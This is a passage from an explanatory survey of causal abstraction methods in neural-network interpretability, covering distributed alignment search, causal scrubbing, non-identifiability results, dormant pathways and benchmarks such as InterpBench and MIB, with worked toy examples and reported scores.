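Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a three-layer network that they had trained to solve hierarchical equality perfectly. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two pair comparisons with an IIA of up to 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60, where chance is about 0.50. In the third layer, DAS did little better than chance, which suggests that the network had already combined the two comparisons by then. They also tested an algorithm that stores the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. It would solve the task equally well, but its IIA never exceeded 0.55. All these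 scores come from the data used to train the rotations, so the high ones may be somewhat inflated.

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not establish what the subspace contains. It might encode the result of the first comparison, or it might encode both objects, with the comparison computed later. To find out, the researchers trained a second rotation inside the subspace and looked for the identity of the first object. The IIA was 0.51, so the subspace seems to encode the result and not the objects.

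The same check gave a different result for BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The researchers had fine-tuned it to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "car" instead of "taxi". DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words with an IIA of 1.00, but a second rotation could split that subspace into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace apparently stored the two words, and their relation was only implicit in the pair.

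### A search inside a language model

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS to also learn the size of each subspace. They applied it to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of deciding whether a price lies between two bounds. Huang and colleagues later used the same task to predict mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

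| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms clearly fit better. They are compatible, because the first tracks one of the second's two comparisons and leaves the other to the final step. Wu and colleagues attribute the second's slightly lower score to the difficulty of aligning two variables at once. The results of the comparisons were easiest to find about a third of the way through the layers, just after the price in the prompt. They appeared again at the last token before the answer, so the model seems to compute them and then copy them forward.

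A rotation with 16.8 million adjustable numbers could fit its training examples by accident, so the researchers tested whether the learned rotations still worked in new conditions. A rotation trained with the bounds $5.49 and $8.49 reached an IIA of 0.95 with the bounds $2.51 and $5.51. Others had an IIA of 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the question, or asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". On an untrained model of the same design, the search reached an IIA as high as 0.69, but the score dropped to zero in all of these checks. IIA on the original task alone would not have reliably shown that the untrained model's apparent structure was an accident of the search.

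A failed search is harder to interpret, because the network may store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate, or it may follow an algorithm that nobody proposed. Wu and colleagues also accept that even when an algorithm reaches perfect IIA, it may not be the only correct abstraction of the network.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a related test in *Causal Scrubbing*. The test starts from the idea that a hypothesis about a network implies which activations one can replace without affecting its behaviour. If the first neuron in the addition network carries only *x* + *y*, then its activation on (1, 2, 3) should be interchangeable with its activation on (0, 3, 8), since *x* + *y* = 3 in both. Replacing the first activation with the second should leave the output for (1, 2, 3) at 6. Network C still outputs 3 + 3 = 6 and passes, but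 Network D outputs 0 + 5 = 5 and fails.

Unlike an interchange intervention, which changes the algorithm's variable and requires the network's answer to change accordingly, causal scrubbing keeps the variable's value and requires the answer to stay the same. Components that play no part in the hypothesis get activations from random inputs. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after this resampling. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, present the method as a way to test claims about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it. Redwood Research used it to study how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another small model recognises balanced brackets.

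Causal scrubbing can also vary a component's activation separately along each route to the output. Suppose one component feeds the output both directly and through a second component. Causal scrubbing treats the first component as two copies, one for each route, and can give each copy an activation from a different input. An ordinary interchange intervention gives the component a single activation, which goes down both routes. Using different activations exposes some mistakes that interchange interventions can miss, but the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

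Jenner and colleagues compared the two tests with each other and with the full definition of causal abstraction. Each test accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

| What is wrong with the hypothesis | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It includes invented steps that never affect the output | accept | accepts | rejects |
| It merely has every component store its whole input | reject | accepts | rejects |
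| Its errors cancel out on average | reject | may accept | rejects |
| It breaks down only when shared routes carry different inputs | may accept | rejects | may accept |
| It omits one of two duplicate circuits that the network averages | reject | rejects | rejects |

The problem in the second row is the most serious for causal scrubbing. If a researcher hypothesises that every component stores its whole input, no two inputs count as equivalent, so there is nothing to replace. The hypothesis then passes for any network without explaining how it works. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) classify causal scrubbing as a form of ablation, because researchers use the algorithm only to choose replacement inputs and never intervene on it. A good score therefore shows that the information listed in the hypothesis is enough to preserve the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the network processes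 that information in the algorithm's steps.

Interchange interventions can also miss errors in a proposed algorithm if researchers change only one variable at a time, as they did in early studies. Jenner and colleagues built a network that runs five copies of the same computation and outputs the result most of them give. Changing one copy never changes the majority, so an algorithm that assigned the five copies different functions passed every single-variable test. It failed only when several variables changed together.

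### When the match is only partial

Exact abstraction is rare outside hand-built networks, so researchers need to measure how closely an algorithm matches a network. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, proposed measuring the largest error over all interventions. They also showed that when each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of low-level variables, the algorithm is often an exact abstraction of a slightly altered version of the low-level model, and the alteration accounts for all the error.

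The 2025 framework from Geiger and colleagues lets a researcher choose how to score the difference between two results, how often each intervention should occur, and how to summarise the scores. IIA scores each result as right or wrong and takes the average. Other choices can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose one addition network gives an answer that is 1 too low whenever the swapped-in *S* is 10 or more. With random digits that happens for 45% of sources, so its IIA is 55%, its average error is 0.45 and its largest error is 1. Another network is right on 99% of swaps and off by 100 on the rest, so its IIA is 99%, but its average error is 1 and its largest is 100. Which network is the better match depends on what the description is for, and someone worried about rare but large errors would probably choose the first.

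Small errors can also grow before they reach the output. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, and an algorithm that does the same calculation with slightly less precise numbers. Each step matches almost perfectly, but after enough steps the two simulations disagree completely. A test that compares only outputs would therefore reject a description that is nearly right. Jenner and colleagues instead propose learning an explicit map for every variable and checking each step separately. However, such a test often accepts a description that leaves out a duplicate circuit.

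A low score may also mean that the network uses different algorithms for different inputs. An addition network might compute *x* + *y* first on some inputs and *y* + *z* first on others, so neither algorithm alone would fit well. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, learn a combination of simple algorithms that depends on the input. In tests on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on two toy tasks, these combinations described the network more accurately than single algorithms did. The number of inputs the algorithms explained traded off against the IIA on those inputs, and the method finds the best combination for any level of IIA the researcher requires. This is more informative than a single average, which can't distinguish explaining half the inputs well from explaining all of them badly.

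*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) simplifies the network until a smaller causal model remains, rather than starting from a proposed algorithm. The method replaces some neurons with constants or with simple functions of the remaining neurons. For example, if a neuron's average activation is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, one can delete the neuron and add 6 to the bias in the next layer. The alignment map is fixed in advance and reads off the values of the remaining neurons. Asiaee avoids learned maps because a flexible enough map can give a high IIA even for an untrained network.

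The choice of neurons matters. An existing pruning method removes those whose activations vary least. But multiplying a ReLU neuron's activation by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 makes the neuron seem to vary more without changing what the network computes. When Asiaee rescaled neurons at random, the method's selections before and after overlapped no more than expected by chance. Multiplying each neuron's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights cancels the scaling, and this version selected the same neurons every time.

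On a small image classifier, Asiaee compared the reduced model with the original after the same interchange interventions.

| Neurons kept in the reduced layer | IIA, Asiaee's selection | IIA, lowest variance removed | IIA, random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

Without rescaling, the advantage over the older method is too small to be reliable. More flexible replacements scored 0.39, 0.28 and 0.22 in this test, worse than random selection, so the extra flexibility didn't produce a closer match.

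Asiaee also proves a lower limit on IIA. Let *D* be the average squared difference between the two models' output scores after an intervention. If the original network's top class always leads the next one by at least γ, then

IIA ≥ 1 − 4*D*/γ²

With a lead of at least 2 and *D* = 0.05, the IIA must be at least 95%. The guarantee weakens when the network's top two classes have nearly equal scores, because a tiny difference can then change the answer.

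The reduced model is easier to test than to understand. Even at 25%, the layer has 64 neurons, and someone would have to work out what they compute before calling the result an algorithm.

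## Does a perfect match show that the network runs that algorithm?

Two results from 2025 make it unsafe to conclude that a network runs an algorithm just because the algorithm reaches an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. If researchers may use any alignment map, almost any algorithm can score 100% on almost any network that solves the task. Even with very simple maps, one tiny network can match thousands of conflicting descriptions.

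### A map flexible enough to match anything

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the rotation that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses. Any reversible recoding of the layer will do, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what follows if one allows all such recodings. Under interchange interventions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

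1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every answer stays reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes it the clear winner.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
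5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues proved, for instance, that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one, if one ignores rounding.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose network F computes XOR by copying *a* and *b* into two neurons and then taking their absolute difference. The proposed algorithm computes *P* = *a* AND *b*, then answers (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT *P*. Network F never computes *a* AND *b*, but its two activations together identify the input, so we can number the four possible states and define a new code whose two coordinates both hold that number.

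| Input | Activations | New code | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 1 |

We let the left coordinate stand for *P*, with 4 meaning 1 and any other number meaning 0. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (1, 1), swapping in the source's left coordinate gives the code (4, 3), and the algorithm predicts (1 OR 0) AND NOT 1, which is 0. The code (4, 3) never occurs in a normal run, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We choose 5 and 5, for which the network outputs 0. If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1), the code is (2, 4) and the algorithm predicts 1, so we let that code stand for 5 and 6. For each of the twelve mixed codes like these, we can pick unused activations that make the network output what the algorithm predicts. IIA is then 100%, but only because we wrote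 the algorithm's answers into the map.

The general proof does this layer by layer. Each layer's activations identify the input, so they determine the value of every variable in the algorithm. Every answer stays reachable, so some activations will produce whatever the algorithm predicts after a swap. The inputs are countable, so there are always unused activations available for the map. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem guarantees that it exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples.

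### Perfect scores on untrained models

To see what researchers can learn in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can represent much more complicated recodings. They began with hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects. Rotations again did much worse in the network's third layer, but non-linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA in all three layers. The earlier failure in the third layer may therefore have occurred because a rotation couldn't extract the two comparisons, not because the network had already combined them. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights.

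They then studied indirect object identification (IOI) in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the person giving the drink was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't guarantee this match, because these models can't do the task at all.

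The map needed for a good match became simpler during training. An eight-layer map matched the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the first, even though the model began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 training steps. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations came close only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Training seems to move the variable into a form that simple maps can pick out. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task by itself.

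Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they had chosen themselves. The formulas (*p* AND *q*) OR (*q* AND *r*) and *q* AND (*p* OR *r*) compute the same function, where *p*, *q* and *r* are each true if a certain pair of objects matches. The researchers trained some networks to hold the intermediate values of the first formula in their second layer, and others to hold those of the second. With rotations, the correct formula scored perfectly in that layer and the other scored only about 0.75 or 0.65. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished. This is more worrying than the result for untrained networks, which is easy to dismiss because nobody would ask which algorithm they run. Here the non-linear maps hid a real difference that rotations had revealed.

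For an algorithm that stores the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the last step, IIA stayed near 50% on the hierarchical equality network with every map tested, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The non-linear map reached at most 0.55 on its own training examples when there were 1.28 million of them, but more than 0.99 when there were only 1,000, so it probably had the capacity to memorise a thousand cases but not a million. The network's activations still contained the necessary information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave identical activations, but many were very close together. The smallest distance between two inputs was about 0.085, and by the third layer it was about 0.0003.

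### The same argument in philosophy

The theorem resembles an old objection to early philosophical accounts of computation. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 gave well-known versions of it. Suppose a stone passes through four temperatures in a morning, and a program passes through four states. We can pair the temperatures with the states in order, so that every step of the program has a counterpart in the stone. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that this ignores structure. In his account, a program's state has several components, and a system that implements the program must have a separate part for each component, with the same causal relations between the parts.

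The stone fails that test, but Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger version of the old argument. The maps in the theorem give each variable its own coordinate, and interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts. Adding causal requirements therefore doesn't remove the problem if any map is still allowed.

Geiger and colleagues still accept the result. They think it is useful to have a minimal sense of "implements" in which a network implements every algorithm that the theorem covers, because each map gives its user control. Anyone who changes a variable through the map gets the output that the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every claim that a network implements an algorithm in this sense is a good explanation. Researchers see only a sample of a network's behaviour, and most tasks have no complete list of inputs. They usually want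 to know what the network will do with other inputs or after further training.

Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes match in the way that two faces do. If she does this by comparing the members of each pair and then comparing the results, she should be able to do the same with a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. This prediction assumes that the arrows set the same internal variable that the faces did. The map for network F couldn't support such a prediction, because we built it from a list of four known inputs.

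Geiger and colleagues also describe a system that computes whether the first pair of objects matches, and computes the final answer from all four objects at once. Checking whether these two values agree shows whether the second pair matches. This recoding is reversible, so the system counts as implementing the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But changing the first comparison without changing the second requires replacing the rule that computes the final answer, not just setting a value. Many people would say that the system doesn't really run that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this reaction is about whether the explanation is good.

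### Simpler maps and harder tests

One remedy is to allow only rotations, which rules out the construction in the theorem. Another reason to prefer rotations is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map can isolate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. But in 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that smaller, recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences used the direction of their activations to store a symbol and the size to store its position. No rotation can separate two variables stored this way, so a researcher who allows only rotations would miss them. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Researchers who used probes argued for years about how powerful a probe should be and never agreed.

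Another remedy is to test the map on new inputs, but these must differ from the training data more than they do in an ordinary held-out test. The untrained Pythia models scored 100% on sentences outside the map's training data, but those sentences reused names from it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no working match for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still reached 100% with a non-linear map and scored fairly high with a rotation.

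Testing on new names therefore distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, but it is less clear whether such tests can show which of two algorithms a trained network uses. In the experiment with *p*, *q* and *r*, the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so nobody knows whether a harder test would have ruled out the wrong formula. For now, the most convincing evidence is a match that uses a simple map and still holds when the inputs that the map could have memorised are changed.

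Even with a simple map, the wrong algorithm can match the network perfectly if the inputs don't vary independently. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are equal in every case under study. Only one of them affects the output, but an algorithm that uses the other still passes as a valid abstraction. It gives the wrong output when the two inputs differ. One commenter suggested adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct, but the algorithm would still misdescribe how the model works.

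### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The counts from Méloux and colleagues don't depend on flexible maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search exhaustively. They called two explanations incompatible if they account for the same behaviour by the same method, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

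For the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed the logic gates that each neuron could represent, keeping only readings consistent with the gates in earlier layers. The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all.

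Network A, the two-neuron XOR network from the start of this account, shows how one circuit can have several readings. Its first neuron computes ReLU(*a* + *b*), which is 0, 1 or 2. If we count anything above 0 as a 1, the neuron represents OR, and if we count only 2 as a 1, it represents AND. In network A only the OR reading works, because the second neuron already represents AND and the algorithm also needs an OR. If we split the first neuron into two identical copies, each with half the outgoing weight, the output stays the same, but only one copy has to represent OR. We can then read both copies as OR, or either copy as OR and the other as AND, which gives three consistent readings instead of one.

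For the algorithm-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas that compute XOR and are shallow enough to fit in such a network. In this example they tested only two of them, searching for every group of neurons that could represent the intermediate gates. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score did not determine which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it.

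Sun and Toneva make the general point that a given network can be mapped to a given algorithm in more than one way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that exact agreement between two models under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Requiring a separate group of neurons for each variable forces a researcher to specify a location, but the 159 mappings already specify locations, and those locations differ.

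Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks trained on various logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose sharply.

| Strategy | Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because, to keep the search manageable, the researchers skipped circuits that included more than about 70% of the network and did not consider gates spread over several neurons.

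The number fell when one network had to compute several gates at once. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons. The decline was statistically significant up to four gates, but adding a fifth and sixth made no clear difference. Noisier training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of readings.

For a larger case, the researchers trained a network to distinguish MNIST images of handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. The network had too many circuits to list, so they searched only its small final part and found 3,209 that worked. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

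XOR's small number of inputs makes it unusually hard to find a unique explanation of these networks. Apart from noise, there are only four inputs, and only 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to them. Any neuron that we read as on or off must compute one of those 16 functions, so different neurons will often look interchangeable. A task with more inputs gives a researcher more chances to tell them apart. We therefore can't infer much from the counts about how many explanations a language model has. But they do show that passing the usual tests doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should demonstrate it.

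### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that patching along a direction found by DAS can produce the expected output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three neurons:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

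In a normal run, *h*₃ does the copying. The neuron *h*₁ also varies with *x* but is disconnected because its outgoing weight is zero. The neuron *h*₂ could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches along the direction that mixes *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. If *x* is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The two runs differ by 4 in *h*₁ and not at all in *h*₂. Patching along the mixed direction adds 2 to each, so the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the researcher had replaced *x*. The same holds for any other pair of inputs, so IIA is 100% even though the patch never changes *h*₃.

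Makelov and colleagues reported that this also happens in language models. On IOI, they used DAS to find a direction in one of GPT-2's MLP blocks that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although the original circuit analysis had found that block's role negligible. They expect similar directions in most MLP blocks between two components that communicate a feature. They also think dormant pathways explain why a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact in a language model even if the layer doesn't seem to store it. However, they also used DAS to find a direction for the same information about names in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses that direction.

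Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information, which a good method ought to find. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions, which splits a direction into a part that the next layer's weights ignore and a remainder, then patches along the remainder alone. If the effect becomes much smaller, the direction counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues applied the test to *h*₃, which everyone agrees is the right answer in the toy network. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test *h*₃ is an illusion too.

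That calculation depends on whether the remainder, which is shorter than the original direction, is rescaled to full length. Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. They mention that the original code does, and say that this would make the problem worse. In the toy network, however, rescaling brings the output back to 5 for both *h*₃ and the misleading mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂. The test rejects both directions without rescaling and accepts both with it, so neither version distinguishes the right direction from the wrong one. The test may do better in a real MLP block, which has many outputs instead of one.

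Wu and colleagues' objection to the language-model evidence is stronger. The directions that Makelov and colleagues found in MLP blocks had an IIA between 0% and 4.2%, while GPT-2 got 91.6% of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a patch shifted the scores of the two names, and a patch can shift them a lot without changing the answer. A researcher applying the usual standard would have discarded these directions. They are therefore not examples of a perfect match that runs through a dormant pathway, though the toy network proves that such a match is possible.

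The mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂ controls the toy network's output every time, which is enough for someone who only wants control. But it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network copies *x*, because removing both neurons changes nothing in a normal run, while removing *h*₃ destroys the behaviour. A researcher could also notice that the patched activations (3, 2, 1) never occur naturally. The two sides ended up close to agreement, and Geiger, one of the critics, became a co-author of the version that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024.

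### Is one explanation enough?

Méloux and colleagues think the argument over dormant pathways was really about what an explanation is for, and they describe two attitudes to having more than one explanation. The pragmatic attitude is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, even if others do so equally well. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

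The comparison holds only while the competing explanations agree. All the readings of the XOR network give the same answers for its four inputs, but they can disagree about which neurons can be removed without harm. Explanations of a larger network may also disagree about inputs that nobody has tried. Explanations that disagree can't all predict correctly, so a pragmatic researcher still has to say which predictions matter and test them to find out which explanations fail.

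On the stricter view, having many conflicting explanations doesn't amount to understanding, so researchers need criteria that rule more of them out. The simplest would be to choose the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it has one extra node, and in their experiments size didn't single out one explanation. A more demanding option is to apply causal abstraction in full, which would require researchers to account for all of the network's states and give causal evidence for leaving any component out. The usual IIA test doesn't require this. Martina Vilas and colleagues, drawing on neuroscience, proposed in 2024 that researchers seek several independent kinds of evidence for the same explanation. Méloux and colleagues find these last two options promising, but they haven't shown that either leaves a single explanation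 even for XOR, and they accept that the evidence may never do so.

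## How do the methods perform when the algorithm is known in advance?

Nobody knows the right explanation of an ordinary trained network, but researchers can check explanations of networks they have built to run a particular algorithm. Some compile a program directly into weights, while others train a network and penalise it whenever it departs from the program.

### Compiling a program into weights

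RASP is a small programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match what a transformer can do. Every quantity in a RASP program is a list with one value per token. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP block does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. For each position, it selects the positions that meet some condition and averages their values.

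For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An elementwise operation first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, so the input "x a c x" becomes 1, 0, 0, 1. A select-aggregate operation then averages the marks up to and including each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns such programs into transformers. It builds a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each can take. It then translates each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head, assigns them to layers in a workable order, and writes out the weights. Each variable has its own directions in the residual stream, so anyone can look up where the network stores it. In the fraction program, the stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input,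 one for the marks and one for the running fraction.

Trained networks are much messier than compiled ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and that its features never overlap. For the fraction program, the KL divergence between the weight distributions of a compiled network and a normally trained one was 6.87, compared with 0.16 for a network made by their own method. A discovery method may therefore do well on compiled networks just because the unused parts are zero.

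### Training a network to follow a program

A more realistic test network starts with random weights and learns the algorithm by gradient descent. In 2022 Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training, which rewards a network when swapping its activations has the effect the algorithm predicts. Gupta and colleagues found that this method never tests the parts of the network that correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

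Suppose the algorithm computes 3*x* + 2, and the network adds up three neurons with activations 3*x* + 2, *x* and −*x*. Only the first neuron stands for the algorithm's variable. If we replace its activation with its value for another input, the output is what the algorithm predicts, because the other two neurons cancel out. But if we run the network on *x* = 1 and replace only the second neuron's activation with its value for *x* = 4, the output changes from 5 to 8, so a neuron outside the supposed circuit affects the answer.

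Strict interchange intervention training trains a network to give the right answers and to respond to swaps inside the circuit as the algorithm does, and adds a penalty when swaps outside the circuit change the output. Gupta and colleagues used this method to make InterpBench, a collection of 86 networks. They based 85 on RASP programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They trained the 16 main RASP networks until the networks responded correctly to every swap of both kinds on held-out data.

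It is still somewhat uncertain whether these "known circuits" are correct. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuits had large effects, although zero ablation is an unreliable test. In the network for the fraction program, they also replaced every component outside the circuit with its average at the same time. No output stayed within 0.05 of its original value, and 84% stayed within 0.25, a large margin for a number between 0 and 1. Removing many components together can push any network into an unnatural state, so this doesn't prove the circuit is wrong. But training only guarantees that the network passes the swap tests, and a network that passes them all may also fit other algorithms.

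The circuits are also tiny. Khan and colleagues tested language-model agents on 84 of the RASP networks and counted an average of 1.94 components per circuit, whereas the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads. GPT-2 small also uses the same weights for many other tasks, while each InterpBench network performs only one.

### Recovering the known circuit

Discovery methods usually give each connection a score. Researchers can then measure the AUROC, which is the probability that a random connection from the circuit scores higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

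Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep, although neither had been clearly better in earlier tests. EAP did poorly, while EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. EAP's poor performance may be partly an artefact of the benchmark. EAP depends on the gradient at a single point, and gradients in these networks are very small, perhaps because of the strict training.

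On the same 16 cases, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that missed connections made up 72% of EAP's errors, 75% of EAP-IG's and 81% of those from the paper's own method, CircuitLasso. At least on small networks, then, these methods are more likely to miss a connection than to include a spurious one.

The newest scores, from *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), are high. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on known circuits and used it to predict the circuits of networks it had not seen. Its median AUROC on 16 held-out cases was 0.946, and a second method, which they fitted to each network separately, reached 0.950. When they stopped the graph neural network from passing information between connections, its median fell only to 0.926, so most of its accuracy doesn't depend on that information.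 It was also trained only on networks made by strict training, and may have learned to detect traces of that process. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such networks because there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a minimum standard, arguing that a method which can't find its circuits won't explain a large model either. This is reasonable as long as the method doesn't fail because of a peculiarity of the benchmark, such as the small gradients.

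### Behaviour and recovery can disagree

The benchmark *MIB* mostly uses ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, so it has to score circuits by their behaviour. Let *m* be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer that would be right on the contrasting prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit is then

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(everything ablated)) ÷ (*m*(full model) − *m*(everything ablated))

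The benchmark measures *f* for circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model's connections. The first score is the area under the curve of *f* against circuit size, which increases with performance. The second is the area between that curve and 1, which increases with any departure from the full model. If *f* were 1.2 at every size, the first score would be 1.2 and the second 0.2.

*MIB* also includes one network trained to run a known IOI circuit, which lets us compare the two kinds of evidence.

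| Method | AUROC on the known IOI circuit (higher is better) | Departure from GPT-2 small's behaviour on IOI (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching reproduced GPT-2's behaviour best, but in the network whose circuit was known, it ranked connections worse than random scores did. The benchmark's creators used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may have hurt its results. They also note that it measures each connection alone, so it can misjudge the effect of removing several together. A good behavioural score in one network therefore doesn't guarantee that the method will recover the right circuit in another. Because the two columns come from different networks,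 they don't show that exact patching found the wrong circuit in GPT-2.

### Finding a variable

The other half of *MIB* supplies an algorithm and tests how well a method can find one of its variables in a model. For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry from the ones digits. In 17 + 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so the algorithm carries a 1 and outputs 42. If a researcher swaps in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the algorithm outputs 32, and the model should too.

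The table gives the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) in Llama 3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers. Arad and colleagues reported the last two rows, which come from a competition held later in 2025. A dash means there is no result.

| Method | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Carried 1 | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 77 | 54 | 75 |
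| Selected single dimensions | 66 | 47 | 68 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 58 | 38 | 64 |
| Whole activation vector | 46 | 35 | 53 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear function | – | 53 | 84 |
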